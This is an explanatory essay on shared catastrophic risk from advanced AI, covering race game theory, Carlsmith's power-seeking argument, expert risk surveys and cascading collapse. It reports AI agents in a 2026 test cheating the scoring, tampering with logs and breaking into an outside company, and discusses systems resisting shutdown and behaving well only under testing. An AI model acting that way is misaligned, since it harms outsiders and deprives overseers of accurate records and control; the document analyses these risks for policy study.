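# Shared Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI and the Case for International Coordination

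## What makes a catastrophe shared

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause disasters that harm every country, including those that did nothing to cause them. Researchers in AI safety and international relations argue that if rival countries would all suffer from the same disaster, each has a selfish reason to cooperate in preventing it, even without goodwill toward the others.

Suppose two states are building rival AI systems, each hoping for a military lead. One cuts its testing short to stay ahead. Its system starts to act against its operators' intentions, copies itself onto computers abroad and defeats every attempt to shut it down. Power grids and payment networks fail in both countries, even though the other state may have tested its own system with great care. This is a *shared loss*, one that falls on every party, whichever of them caused it. The cause here is a *loss of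 control*, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them any longer.

The rivals in such examples are usually the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026) recounts that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Washington to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most cognitive work. The paper finds little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence, which would greatly exceed humans at nearly all cognitive work.

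### Size and recovery

A *global catastrophe* is an event that severely harms people in most parts of the world. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) note in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that wars and plagues have done this more than once. The influenza pandemic of 1918 is a clear example, but the world recovered from it. Bostrom (2013) observes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the pandemic and both world wars barely show on a graph of world population over the past century.

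An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. To distinguish it from lesser catastrophes, Bostrom uses a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see a larger gap between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the gap between the two wars was very much larger, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. If the surviving one percent eventually rebuild, the first war is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. An existential catastrophe has never happened, as Bostrom remarked in an interview with Global Policy, so there are no past examples to study.

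Humanity could lose its future without going extinct. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists other outcomes that worry people who study these risks, including a war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the whole world.

*Societal collapse* is a rapid, lasting loss of the institutions, trade and services a population depends on. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter equated collapse with a rapid loss of social and political complexity. Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024) object in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* that a society may simplify itself in order to survive. They cite one of Tainter's own examples, the seventh-century Byzantine Empire, which by his account revived itself by slashing its government. They instead define collapse as a pervasive, hard-to-reverse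 loss of a society's capacity to provide such things as food, shelter and security. They compare it to a house in which one wall gives way, the beams shift and the roof comes down. By this definition, a government can fail without the society collapsing, so long as farms, markets and hospitals keep working.

A collapse is a global catastrophe only if it spreads beyond one region, and even a worldwide collapse may not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilization, and he asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain what would prevent rebuilding.

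### Who bears the loss

Bostrom rates a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would hurt them and how likely it is. None of these measures shows how the harm would be divided between rivals, and the case for cooperation depends on that division.

A *private loss* stays with whoever incurs it. For example, when a company launches an AI product that does not work, its investors lose their money and its competitors pick up the customers. In a *transferred loss*, one party gains from another's defeat, as when one state comes to dominate its neighbour. Neither kind gives rivals a common interest in prevention, because the competitors welcome the product's failure and the dominant state wanted to dominate.

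*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence in which a state can win safely, lose safely or meet with catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the *winner's advantage*. When W is 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and when W is 1 the winner takes everything. If W is 0.7, the safe loser still gets 0.3, perhaps because some of the technology's benefits spill across the border. W sets the gap between winner and loser, whereas the *cost of catastrophe*, C, falls on both states and can exceed 1.

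All parties can lose together in three ways.

A catastrophe can be shared because a single event harms everyone. Loss of control is the standard AI example. Roussel and colleagues describe its harm as public because it threatens the developer and its rivals alike. The harm can reach people even if they don't fight each other or make any decision at all.

**Each side destroys the other.** Here the harm results from decisions on both sides, one to attack and the other to retaliate, as nuclear planners have long understood. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would raise the odds of such a war by speeding up the automation of warfare and shortening the time for decisions in a crisis. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, since nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and two governments could each go to war expecting to win.

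**Many small harms add up.** The philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) disputes that restriction and describes a slower path, in which lesser social and ethical harms from AI accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. For example, thousands of banks, ministries and newspapers might each hand a little more of their work to systems they cannot check. Because no single step would ruin anyone, holding back at any one step would not visibly help, which makes slow accumulation hard to address in a treaty.

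Rendall and colleagues name three dangers that a single AI race can pose: one side may overtake the other, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of what they build. The first is a loss for one side but a gain for the other. The other two are shared, although one side could still win a war by disarming the other first.

### Two games that differ in one number

Game theory is the mathematical study of strategic choice. It assigns each outcome a *payoff*, a number for how good the outcome is for one party, judged by that party's own preferences rather than by a moral standard. Bostrom counts at least ten million billion future lives when he weighs how bad extinction would be, because he wants an ethical ranking. Those lives affect a government's payoff only to the extent that the government cares about them.

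Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives State 1's payoffs, and State 2's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Prisoner's dilemma | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **State 1 races** | **4** | 1 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. State 1 therefore does better by racing either way, and so does State 2. Both race and end with 1, though each would have had 3 if both had held back. Mutual racing is the only *equilibrium*, meaning the only pair of choices where neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. A game with this structure is called a *prisoner's dilemma*.

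Now suppose each state comes to believe that sprinting alone would quite likely end in a disaster that strikes it too. Each then lowers the value it assigns to that outcome from 4 to 2.

| Trust dilemma | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **State 1 races** | **2** | 1 |

Each state now does best by holding back if the other does, since 3 beats 2, but it still does best by racing if the other races. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race, and each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other. This is a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt. A state may race only because it fears the other will, with no wish to exploit it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the dangers of racing would lead each state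 to prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

How large must the shared cost be before one game turns into the other? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive an exact condition. In their model two equally placed countries each pick a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives safety less attention, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. At equal paces each has an even chance. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x, so accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. If either country accelerates, both pay C for certain. The temptation to accelerate against a restrained rival is therefore

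(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second).

When the temptation exceeds C, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the form of the trust dilemma. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 0.25, the temptation is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if C is 1 and in a coordination game if C is 3.

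The model also explains why the right-hand column of the tables favours racing in both games. If the other country races, a country bears C whether or not it races too, so C does not affect its choice. Racing still improves its chance of coming first, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large C is.

### Two hard cases

A shared loss is harder to define when the parties differ in what they can withstand or in what they want. A pandemic, perhaps from a pathogen designed with the help of AI, would cross borders quickly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the omicron strain of COVID-19 infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of appearing. But if one state already had enough effective vaccine for its whole population, most of its citizens would live while its rival's died in large numbers. The vaccinated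 state's trade would still suffer; the same paper attributes a global recession to the quarantines and lockdowns of the COVID-19 years.

The pandemic has a shared part, the recession, and a part that falls mainly on the state without the vaccine. Whether the vaccine holder loses on balance depends on its preferences. If the recession is a loss of 2 units to it and it puts no value on its rival's weakness, it would rather the pandemic had never begun. If it values that weakness at 3, it comes out ahead by 1, and the deaths abroad become a transferred loss. Unequal exposure weakens the common interest even when both states still lose on balance.

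In the other hard case, one state builds a superintelligence, keeps it under control and uses it to subdue all the others. Katzke and Futerman take this possibility seriously because the argument for racing rests on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If the resulting regime were oppressive and permanent, it would belong on Greaves's list of existential catastrophes, yet the conquering government would have got what it wanted. An existential catastrophe is therefore not always a shared loss, and shared losses include lesser events such as recessions.

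Whether a catastrophe is shared also depends on which parties are counted. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in command of such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own compatriots, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. By this account, the citizens of the winning state lose along with everyone else, and only its rulers win. However, predicting what states will do requires looking at the payoffs to the people who make the decision.

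### The argument for coordination

With these terms in place, the case for coordination runs as follows.

1. A catastrophe from advanced AI is possible.
2. It would strike all parties, whichever of them caused it.
3. Each party ranks it below its other outcomes, defeat included.
4. Each party can make it less likely by restraint.
5. So each party has its own reason to coordinate with the others.

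The first claim is about the technology, and experts disagree about how hard it would be to control a superintelligence. The claim that everyone would suffer excludes many of the harms people fear from AI, including conquest by a state whose systems work perfectly. Step 4 also needs care. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a single accelerated programme is enough to cause the full harm to both countries, so restraint by one country does not improve safety unless the other holds back too.

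Step 3 is a claim about preferences, and Katzke and Futerman show with an example how much depends on it. A US government close to building superintelligence sees a 10 percent chance that its own system would escape control and threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. The government considers those two endings equally bad, so it builds, preferring a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome to a 20 percent chance. The fact that loss of control would also destroy China does not affect its decision.

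By the same arithmetic, coordination could make holding back the safer course for such a government, even if it still regarded defeat as no better than extinction. If we ignore any benefit from winning, that would be true once an agreement the government could verify brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

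## The argument that losing control of AI would harm everyone

The case for shared ruin depends mostly on loss of control, so it is only as strong as the steps that lead there. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets these steps out as six premises. He has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they represent fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070:

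1. Developers will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do, but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
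6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six hold at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. He called the figure "highly-unstable".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a far stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think humans will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that machine ability has no ceiling at the human level, that the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot read a system's plans because developers "grow" neural networks rather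 than design them. Carlsmith thinks people may well notice and fix such problems in time, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt.

### Building capable systems with unintended goals

The best reason to expect very capable systems is that the human brain is a poor guide to what is possible. Carlsmith points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor can run two billion cycles a second. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Developers have a commercial reason to make such systems act for themselves, since customers will pay more for an assistant that finishes a job than for one that only advises. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, warns in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand over more and more power as AI automates the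 economy.

However, greater intelligence may not bring control. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Developers could also sell narrow tools that each complete one task and stop. If customers were content with such tools, the argument would be considerably weaker, but a company that offers a more independent system may win their business.

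Advanced AI systems might have the wrong goals because developers do not write those goals line by line. They reward behaviour they like during training, and a system that shares their aims may behave just like one that has only learned what earns the reward. Getting AI systems to pursue what people intend is called *alignment*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the team working on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, said researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The article also describes Anthropic experiments in which models behaved deceptively or attempted blackmail in simulated settings.

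Carlsmith himself raises the good objection that humans choose how to train AI systems and can discard the ones that fail, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Anthropic's researchers also designed their experiments to bring out bad behaviour, and Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low. But even if safe systems are possible, the premise holds if an unsafe one is cheaper or quicker to build and looks good when the company decides to release it.

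### Resisting correction and gaining power

An AI system may seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because money, computing capacity and freedom from being switched off would help it achieve a great many objectives. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup. An AI system with a plan of its own might work against the people trying to stop it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and adds the precondition that some systems know they are AI and can tell training from deployment. Such a system might behave well during testing and change its behaviour afterwards.

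Although power is useful in general, a particular system may have little reason to seek it. A program asked to translate a contract gains nothing by taking over a power station, and the attempt might get it shut down before it finishes the translation. The worry applies mainly to systems with long-term goals and a realistic way of gaining power.

A hostile AI system would still have to be capable of defeating humanity. Carlsmith's premise concerns the combined power-seeking of many systems, so no single system has to do this alone. Software can run as thousands of copies at once, and people may already have given those copies access to banks, laboratories and weapons. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says a superintelligent system might trick people into doing the physical work, including making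 a deadly virus.

Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies in the same article that making such a virus takes a delicate sequence of steps, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. His objection applies to any plan that needs new physical equipment, since experiments take time and machinery breaks. Humans would also resist. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, governments would presumably act before the damage became irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would foresee that reaction and avoid giving warning. A series of less capable systems could hardly do that, so their early failures would be more useful to the people trying to control them.

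### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days to investigate. Two came from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

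*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used the board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that around 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

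This is direct evidence for part of Carlsmith's argument. The agents had a narrow objective, which was to score well. In pursuing it, they cooperated on a large scale, attacked an outside company, and interfered with the records people would use to check on them, none of which required hostility to humans or a wish to rule them.

The attack is much weaker evidence for the later premises. The agents were trying to get a test score, and nothing suggests that they were seeking lasting power or could have kept it. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars. We also don't know how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder lists questions METR wants investigators of such incidents to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.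 One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in their personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Because people had set up the tests wrongly, these cases are weaker evidence of unintended goals than the Hugging Face attack, but they do show that a safety-minded developer can let a dangerous test reach real systems.

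In both companies' cases, the direct harm fell on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and could not have prevented the harm by being more careful with its own models. The harm spilled over from one party to another, which falls well short of a loss for everyone. If developers expect others to bear most of the damage, they have less reason to be careful than the argument that everyone would be harmed implies.

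### From lost control to a loss for everyone

People often infer that everyone loses if humans lose control of AI, without noticing that this is an inference. Carlsmith's argument makes it implicitly in the premise about scale, which says that nearly all of humanity loses power. His threshold for serious damage, a trillion dollars, was about one percent of the world's output in 2021, and damage of that size could fall almost entirely on one country. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect that worse damage would reach other countries.

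Borders offer little protection against software. A system trying to avoid shutdown would have reason to keep copies in many countries, so that no single government could reach them all. A country without an AI industry would not be safe either. Its people could still threaten the system by building a rival or bombing a data centre, and the system could still use the country's land and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to die because a superintelligence would use the planet's matter and energy for its own ends, as a builder destroys an anthill without disliking ants. Soares told Scripps News that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying".

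A state could not expect to be safe from an AI system just because its own engineers had built it. Ownership might even be a disadvantage, because the owner has the passwords, knows where the computers are and can cut the power. A system trying to avoid correction would therefore have the most reason to disable or deceive its owner first.

These reasons apply best to a system that is far more capable than humans and has permanently escaped human control. In less extreme cases the harm would be more uneven. Suppose a system copies itself abroad and pays for its computing by fraud. Countries with strong cyber-defences would lose some money, while poorly defended ones might lose their banking systems. The government of a well-defended country could decide that the damage to its rivals was worth its own losses.

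A system with unintended goals might also favour one country. Training could leave it attached to the country that made it, or it might bargain with a weak government, offering military help in return for electricity and protection. The favoured government would gain from everyone else's loss, at least for as long as the system needed it. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the bargain to end badly, but a government that expected to lose a war might accept it anyway.

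Some people would not regard a loss of human power as a disaster. Carlsmith objects only to a loss of power that uncontrolled systems impose on humans, and does not assume that humans should always stay in charge. Many would call it an existential catastrophe if such a system kept people safe and prosperous but never let them govern again. A government that feared conquest by a rival might still prefer that outcome to defeat.

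The claim that everyone would lose is most secure for a complete and permanent loss of control, which requires the most premises to be true. Milder failures seem more likely, but their harm would be shared least evenly. People might also lose influence slowly without any AI system seizing power, but that needs a separate argument.

### Multiplying the premises

The chance that all six premises are true is the product of their probabilities, where each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. The table uses invented figures rather than Carlsmith's. The outer columns lower or raise every probability by 0.1.

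| Premise | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable to build | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Strong incentives | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Highly damaging power-seeking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Nearly all humans lose power | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| An existential catastrophe | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **All six** | **2%** | **6%** | **15%** |

Two people whose probabilities differ by only 0.2 on each premise can therefore reach final estimates that differ by a factor of more than seven. Changing one probability has much less effect. Raising only the chance that nearly all humans lose power, from 0.4 to 0.5, increases the product from 6.1 to 7.7 percent. But a person's probabilities for the premises tend to be high or low together. Someone who trusts engineers to find and fix faults, for example, will give lower figures for several premises.

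Critics complain that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises makes risks look too small. People may multiply correctly but choose the wrong probabilities. To estimate whether nearly all humans would lose power, we have to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite their developers' efforts. In that world, alignment has turned out to be hard, so the later premises look more plausible than they do today. Anyone who pictures the present world when estimating each probability will pick numbers that are too low.

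A single chain also leaves out other ways to reach the same disaster. Carlsmith says he is examining "a very specific type of worry", and that AI could cause existential catastrophes in other ways. Suppose there are three other routes, each independent of the rest and each with a 2 percent chance. The chance of catastrophe by at least one route is then

1 − (0.939 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 0.12,

which is about twice the 6 percent from the table.

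This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 6 percent as the total risk from AI. But it supports coordination less than it first appears to, because some of the other routes, such as a permanent dictatorship, may not harm everyone. The original chain may also need another premise, that every government able to build the system would be worse off after the disaster. If that premise has a probability of 0.8, the estimate falls from 6.1 percent to 4.9 percent. Since adding routes raises the estimate and adding premises lowers it, people can get the number they want by choosing what to add.

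### Asking the experts

Another approach is to ask AI researchers for their overall estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent ranging from 0 to 70 percent.

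That question set no deadline and did not mention loss of control, so the answers may also cover misuse and war. It also combined extinction with a loss of power that people might survive. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Only 15 percent of the people invited took part, so worried researchers may have been overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader Katja Grace, argues that such a bias did not produce the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and hardly anyone dropped out on reaching the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole group, 5 percent. This is good evidence that campaigners did not inflate the figure, but it also raises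 doubts about how much expertise went into it.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the same general question had doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean was 18.3 percent, only about two points higher than in 2023. Many people probably answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion could move the median that far. When the researchers pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent, and 26 percent answered at least 25 percent.

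The response rate had fallen to 10 percent, and the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues in question. The answers also came more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, and they depended heavily on how questions were worded. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, but they gave 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated, even though the two events seem nearly the same.

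The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks about narrower outcomes. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in May and June 2026. One question was about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The table shows the experts' median answers.

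| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. These forecasts measure something closer to global catastrophe than to existential catastrophe, because they would include a disaster that killed a billion people even if the rest recovered, but would leave out a takeover in which nobody died.

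Experts' estimates vary greatly with the size of the disaster they are asked about. When the Institute asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert put the chance at 62 percent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a better than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

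Those two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. The Institute's experts gave a one in four chance that the harmful event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Combined with the 62 percent, that makes the chance of any such event by then roughly 15 percent. The other panel's eighteen 10 percent risks would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent. They surely overlap, which lowers that figure, but the gap between the panels could still be very large.

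Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulated or slowed development. According to International Business Times, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

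People can also mistake a repeated estimate for new evidence. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than those of humans. He thinks the models were probably repeating what people had already written, including the published surveys.

Models of an AI race use numbers from the same surveys. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so the probability of safety, q, is 0.85. They cite the share of researchers who gave extreme outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, but acknowledge that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent. However, half of a group giving an event at least a 10 percent chance does not imply that the chance is 15 percent.

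The difference could change a state's decision. A safe win is worth 1 in that model. Suppose the loss from catastrophe, C, is 10. If q is 0.85, the expected loss from catastrophe is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is more than the value of a safe win. If q is 0.95, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less.

### The "normal technology" objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) argues that AI extinction forecasts have neither basis, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Forecasters must rely on personal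 judgement, and there is no good way to test it. If one forecaster says 1 percent and another says 20, humanity's survival over the next ten years would be consistent with both estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such guesses.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a related complaint, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of doom are not. Her objection applies to "AI will kill everyone some day", but researchers can already test some of the argument's premises. For example, they can check whether systems hide their actions from their overseers. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack reported in August that agents had tried to tamper with logs.

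AI Impacts replies that governments have to guess how large the danger is, whether they let companies continue or restrict them. The *FAQ* acknowledges that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and treats them as a reason to investigate further. That seems right, but such forecasts cannot support an argument for coordination that only works if the risk is 15 percent rather than 5.

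In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premises themselves. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Companies have to reorganise their work to use a new technology well, and hospitals and power companies demand proof that it is safe. They also distinguish between what a system can do and how much power people give it. An operator who cannot guarantee a system's goals can still limit its access, monitor its actions and keep a way to shut it off. On this view, Carlsmith's premises are too pessimistic about incentives, since careful customers will not hand over control, and about scale, since a contained system cannot take control.

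Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the old story of a machine that ruins the world by following an order too literally. They argue that a system that misunderstood people so badly would fail at ordinary work long before anyone gave it dangerous powers. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree with this and still be worried, because the superintelligence they describe would understand what people wanted but would not care.

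The Hugging Face attack complicates both sides' arguments. Slow adoption by customers did not prevent it, because the agents were running in a developer's own test. If the most dangerous systems appear first inside the companies that build them, caution by hospitals and power companies will come too late. But Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI's failure to contain its agents does not prove that containment is impossible.

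The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can correct their mistakes faster than the systems improve. If OpenAI's repairs after July also hold for much more capable agents, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the stronger argument. Carlsmith's later premises will look more likely if each new generation defeats the safeguards that contained the last one.

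## How societies could collapse without an AI takeover

AI could ruin a society even if every system stayed under its operators' control. Criminals or hostile states could use it to attack financial networks and power grids. Governments could go to war over who builds superintelligence first. Employers and government agencies could replace people with AI so thoroughly that ordinary citizens lost their influence over their country.

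These disasters would arrive at different speeds. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University separates *decisive* catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from *accumulative* ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until some trigger makes it collapse permanently. An ordinary storm might be enough of a trigger if people no longer believe any news source and the power grid has no spare capacity.

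A war over superintelligence would be sudden, while people might lose their influence over many years. In cascading failures, weaknesses build up slowly, but the breakdown may take only days.

### Failures that spread

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) compares the stress on a society with its capacity to cope. A crisis begins when the stress exceeds the capacity. Suppose an electricity system can cope with 12 units of stress. If a heatwave adds 6 and a cyberattack adds 5, the system can cope with the total of 11. But if the operator has replaced its experienced engineers with AI, and without them the system can cope with only 10, the same heatwave and cyberattack cause a blackout. AI can therefore do harm either by adding stress or by reducing the capacity to cope with it.

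A blackout disrupts many other systems because they run on electricity. Card payments stop, filling stations cannot pump fuel, and hospitals start using up the diesel for their generators. Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that failures now spread further because connections between systems are denser and faster than they used to be.

Institutions and technologies have also become more alike, so they are more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose three banks each have a 1 percent chance of a serious software failure on a given day. If they use unrelated software, the chance that all three fail on the same day is one in a million. If all three depend on the same AI model, and the failure comes from a flaw in that model, the chance is one in a hundred.

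A cascade could start with an attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. A cascade could also start with a mistake. Kasirzadeh describes errors that grow as one AI system builds on the faulty output of another. For example, a trading system might misprice a company's bonds, and a bank's lending system might then cut off the company's credit because of that price.

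A failure would cause societal collapse only if it spread to several essential services faster than people could isolate it, then lasted until shops and hospitals ran out of supplies. Lasting that long is the least likely of these steps, as the 2008 financial crisis suggests.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues think oil played a large part in the 2008 banking crisis. Between January and June that year, the price of a barrel rose from $90 to nearly $150, and in early June American petrol passed $4 a gallon. Many households in the new outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida had precarious finances and long drives to work, often of two hours or more. As petrol prices rose, more of these households stopped paying their mortgages, and securities backed by those mortgages lost their value.

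The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Banks could no longer tell which of their trading partners were solvent, so they stopped doing business with one another. Global trade collapsed, and the economies of every major region began shrinking at once. Demand for oil fell so fast that the price dropped by nearly $100 a barrel in three months.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about what triggered the crisis, so the role of petrol is less certain than the role of the banks. But the crisis did spread from one industry to another and then around the world within months. It stopped after central banks injected trillions of dollars and governments nationalised failing banks, and most people never went without food or electricity. To do more damage, an AI-driven cascade would have to disable the institutions that carry out such rescues,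 perhaps by taking down the payment systems that central banks use.

A cascade would hurt people who had nothing to do with its cause. The average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008, partly because farming depends on oil, and several exporting countries pushed it higher by banning food exports. Malnutrition rose for a time in poor countries. Places that grow their own food, still use cash and can run their power stations by hand would be the most likely to escape.

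A society will probably recover from a cascade if engineers and spare parts survive, though repairs depend on each other too. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work.

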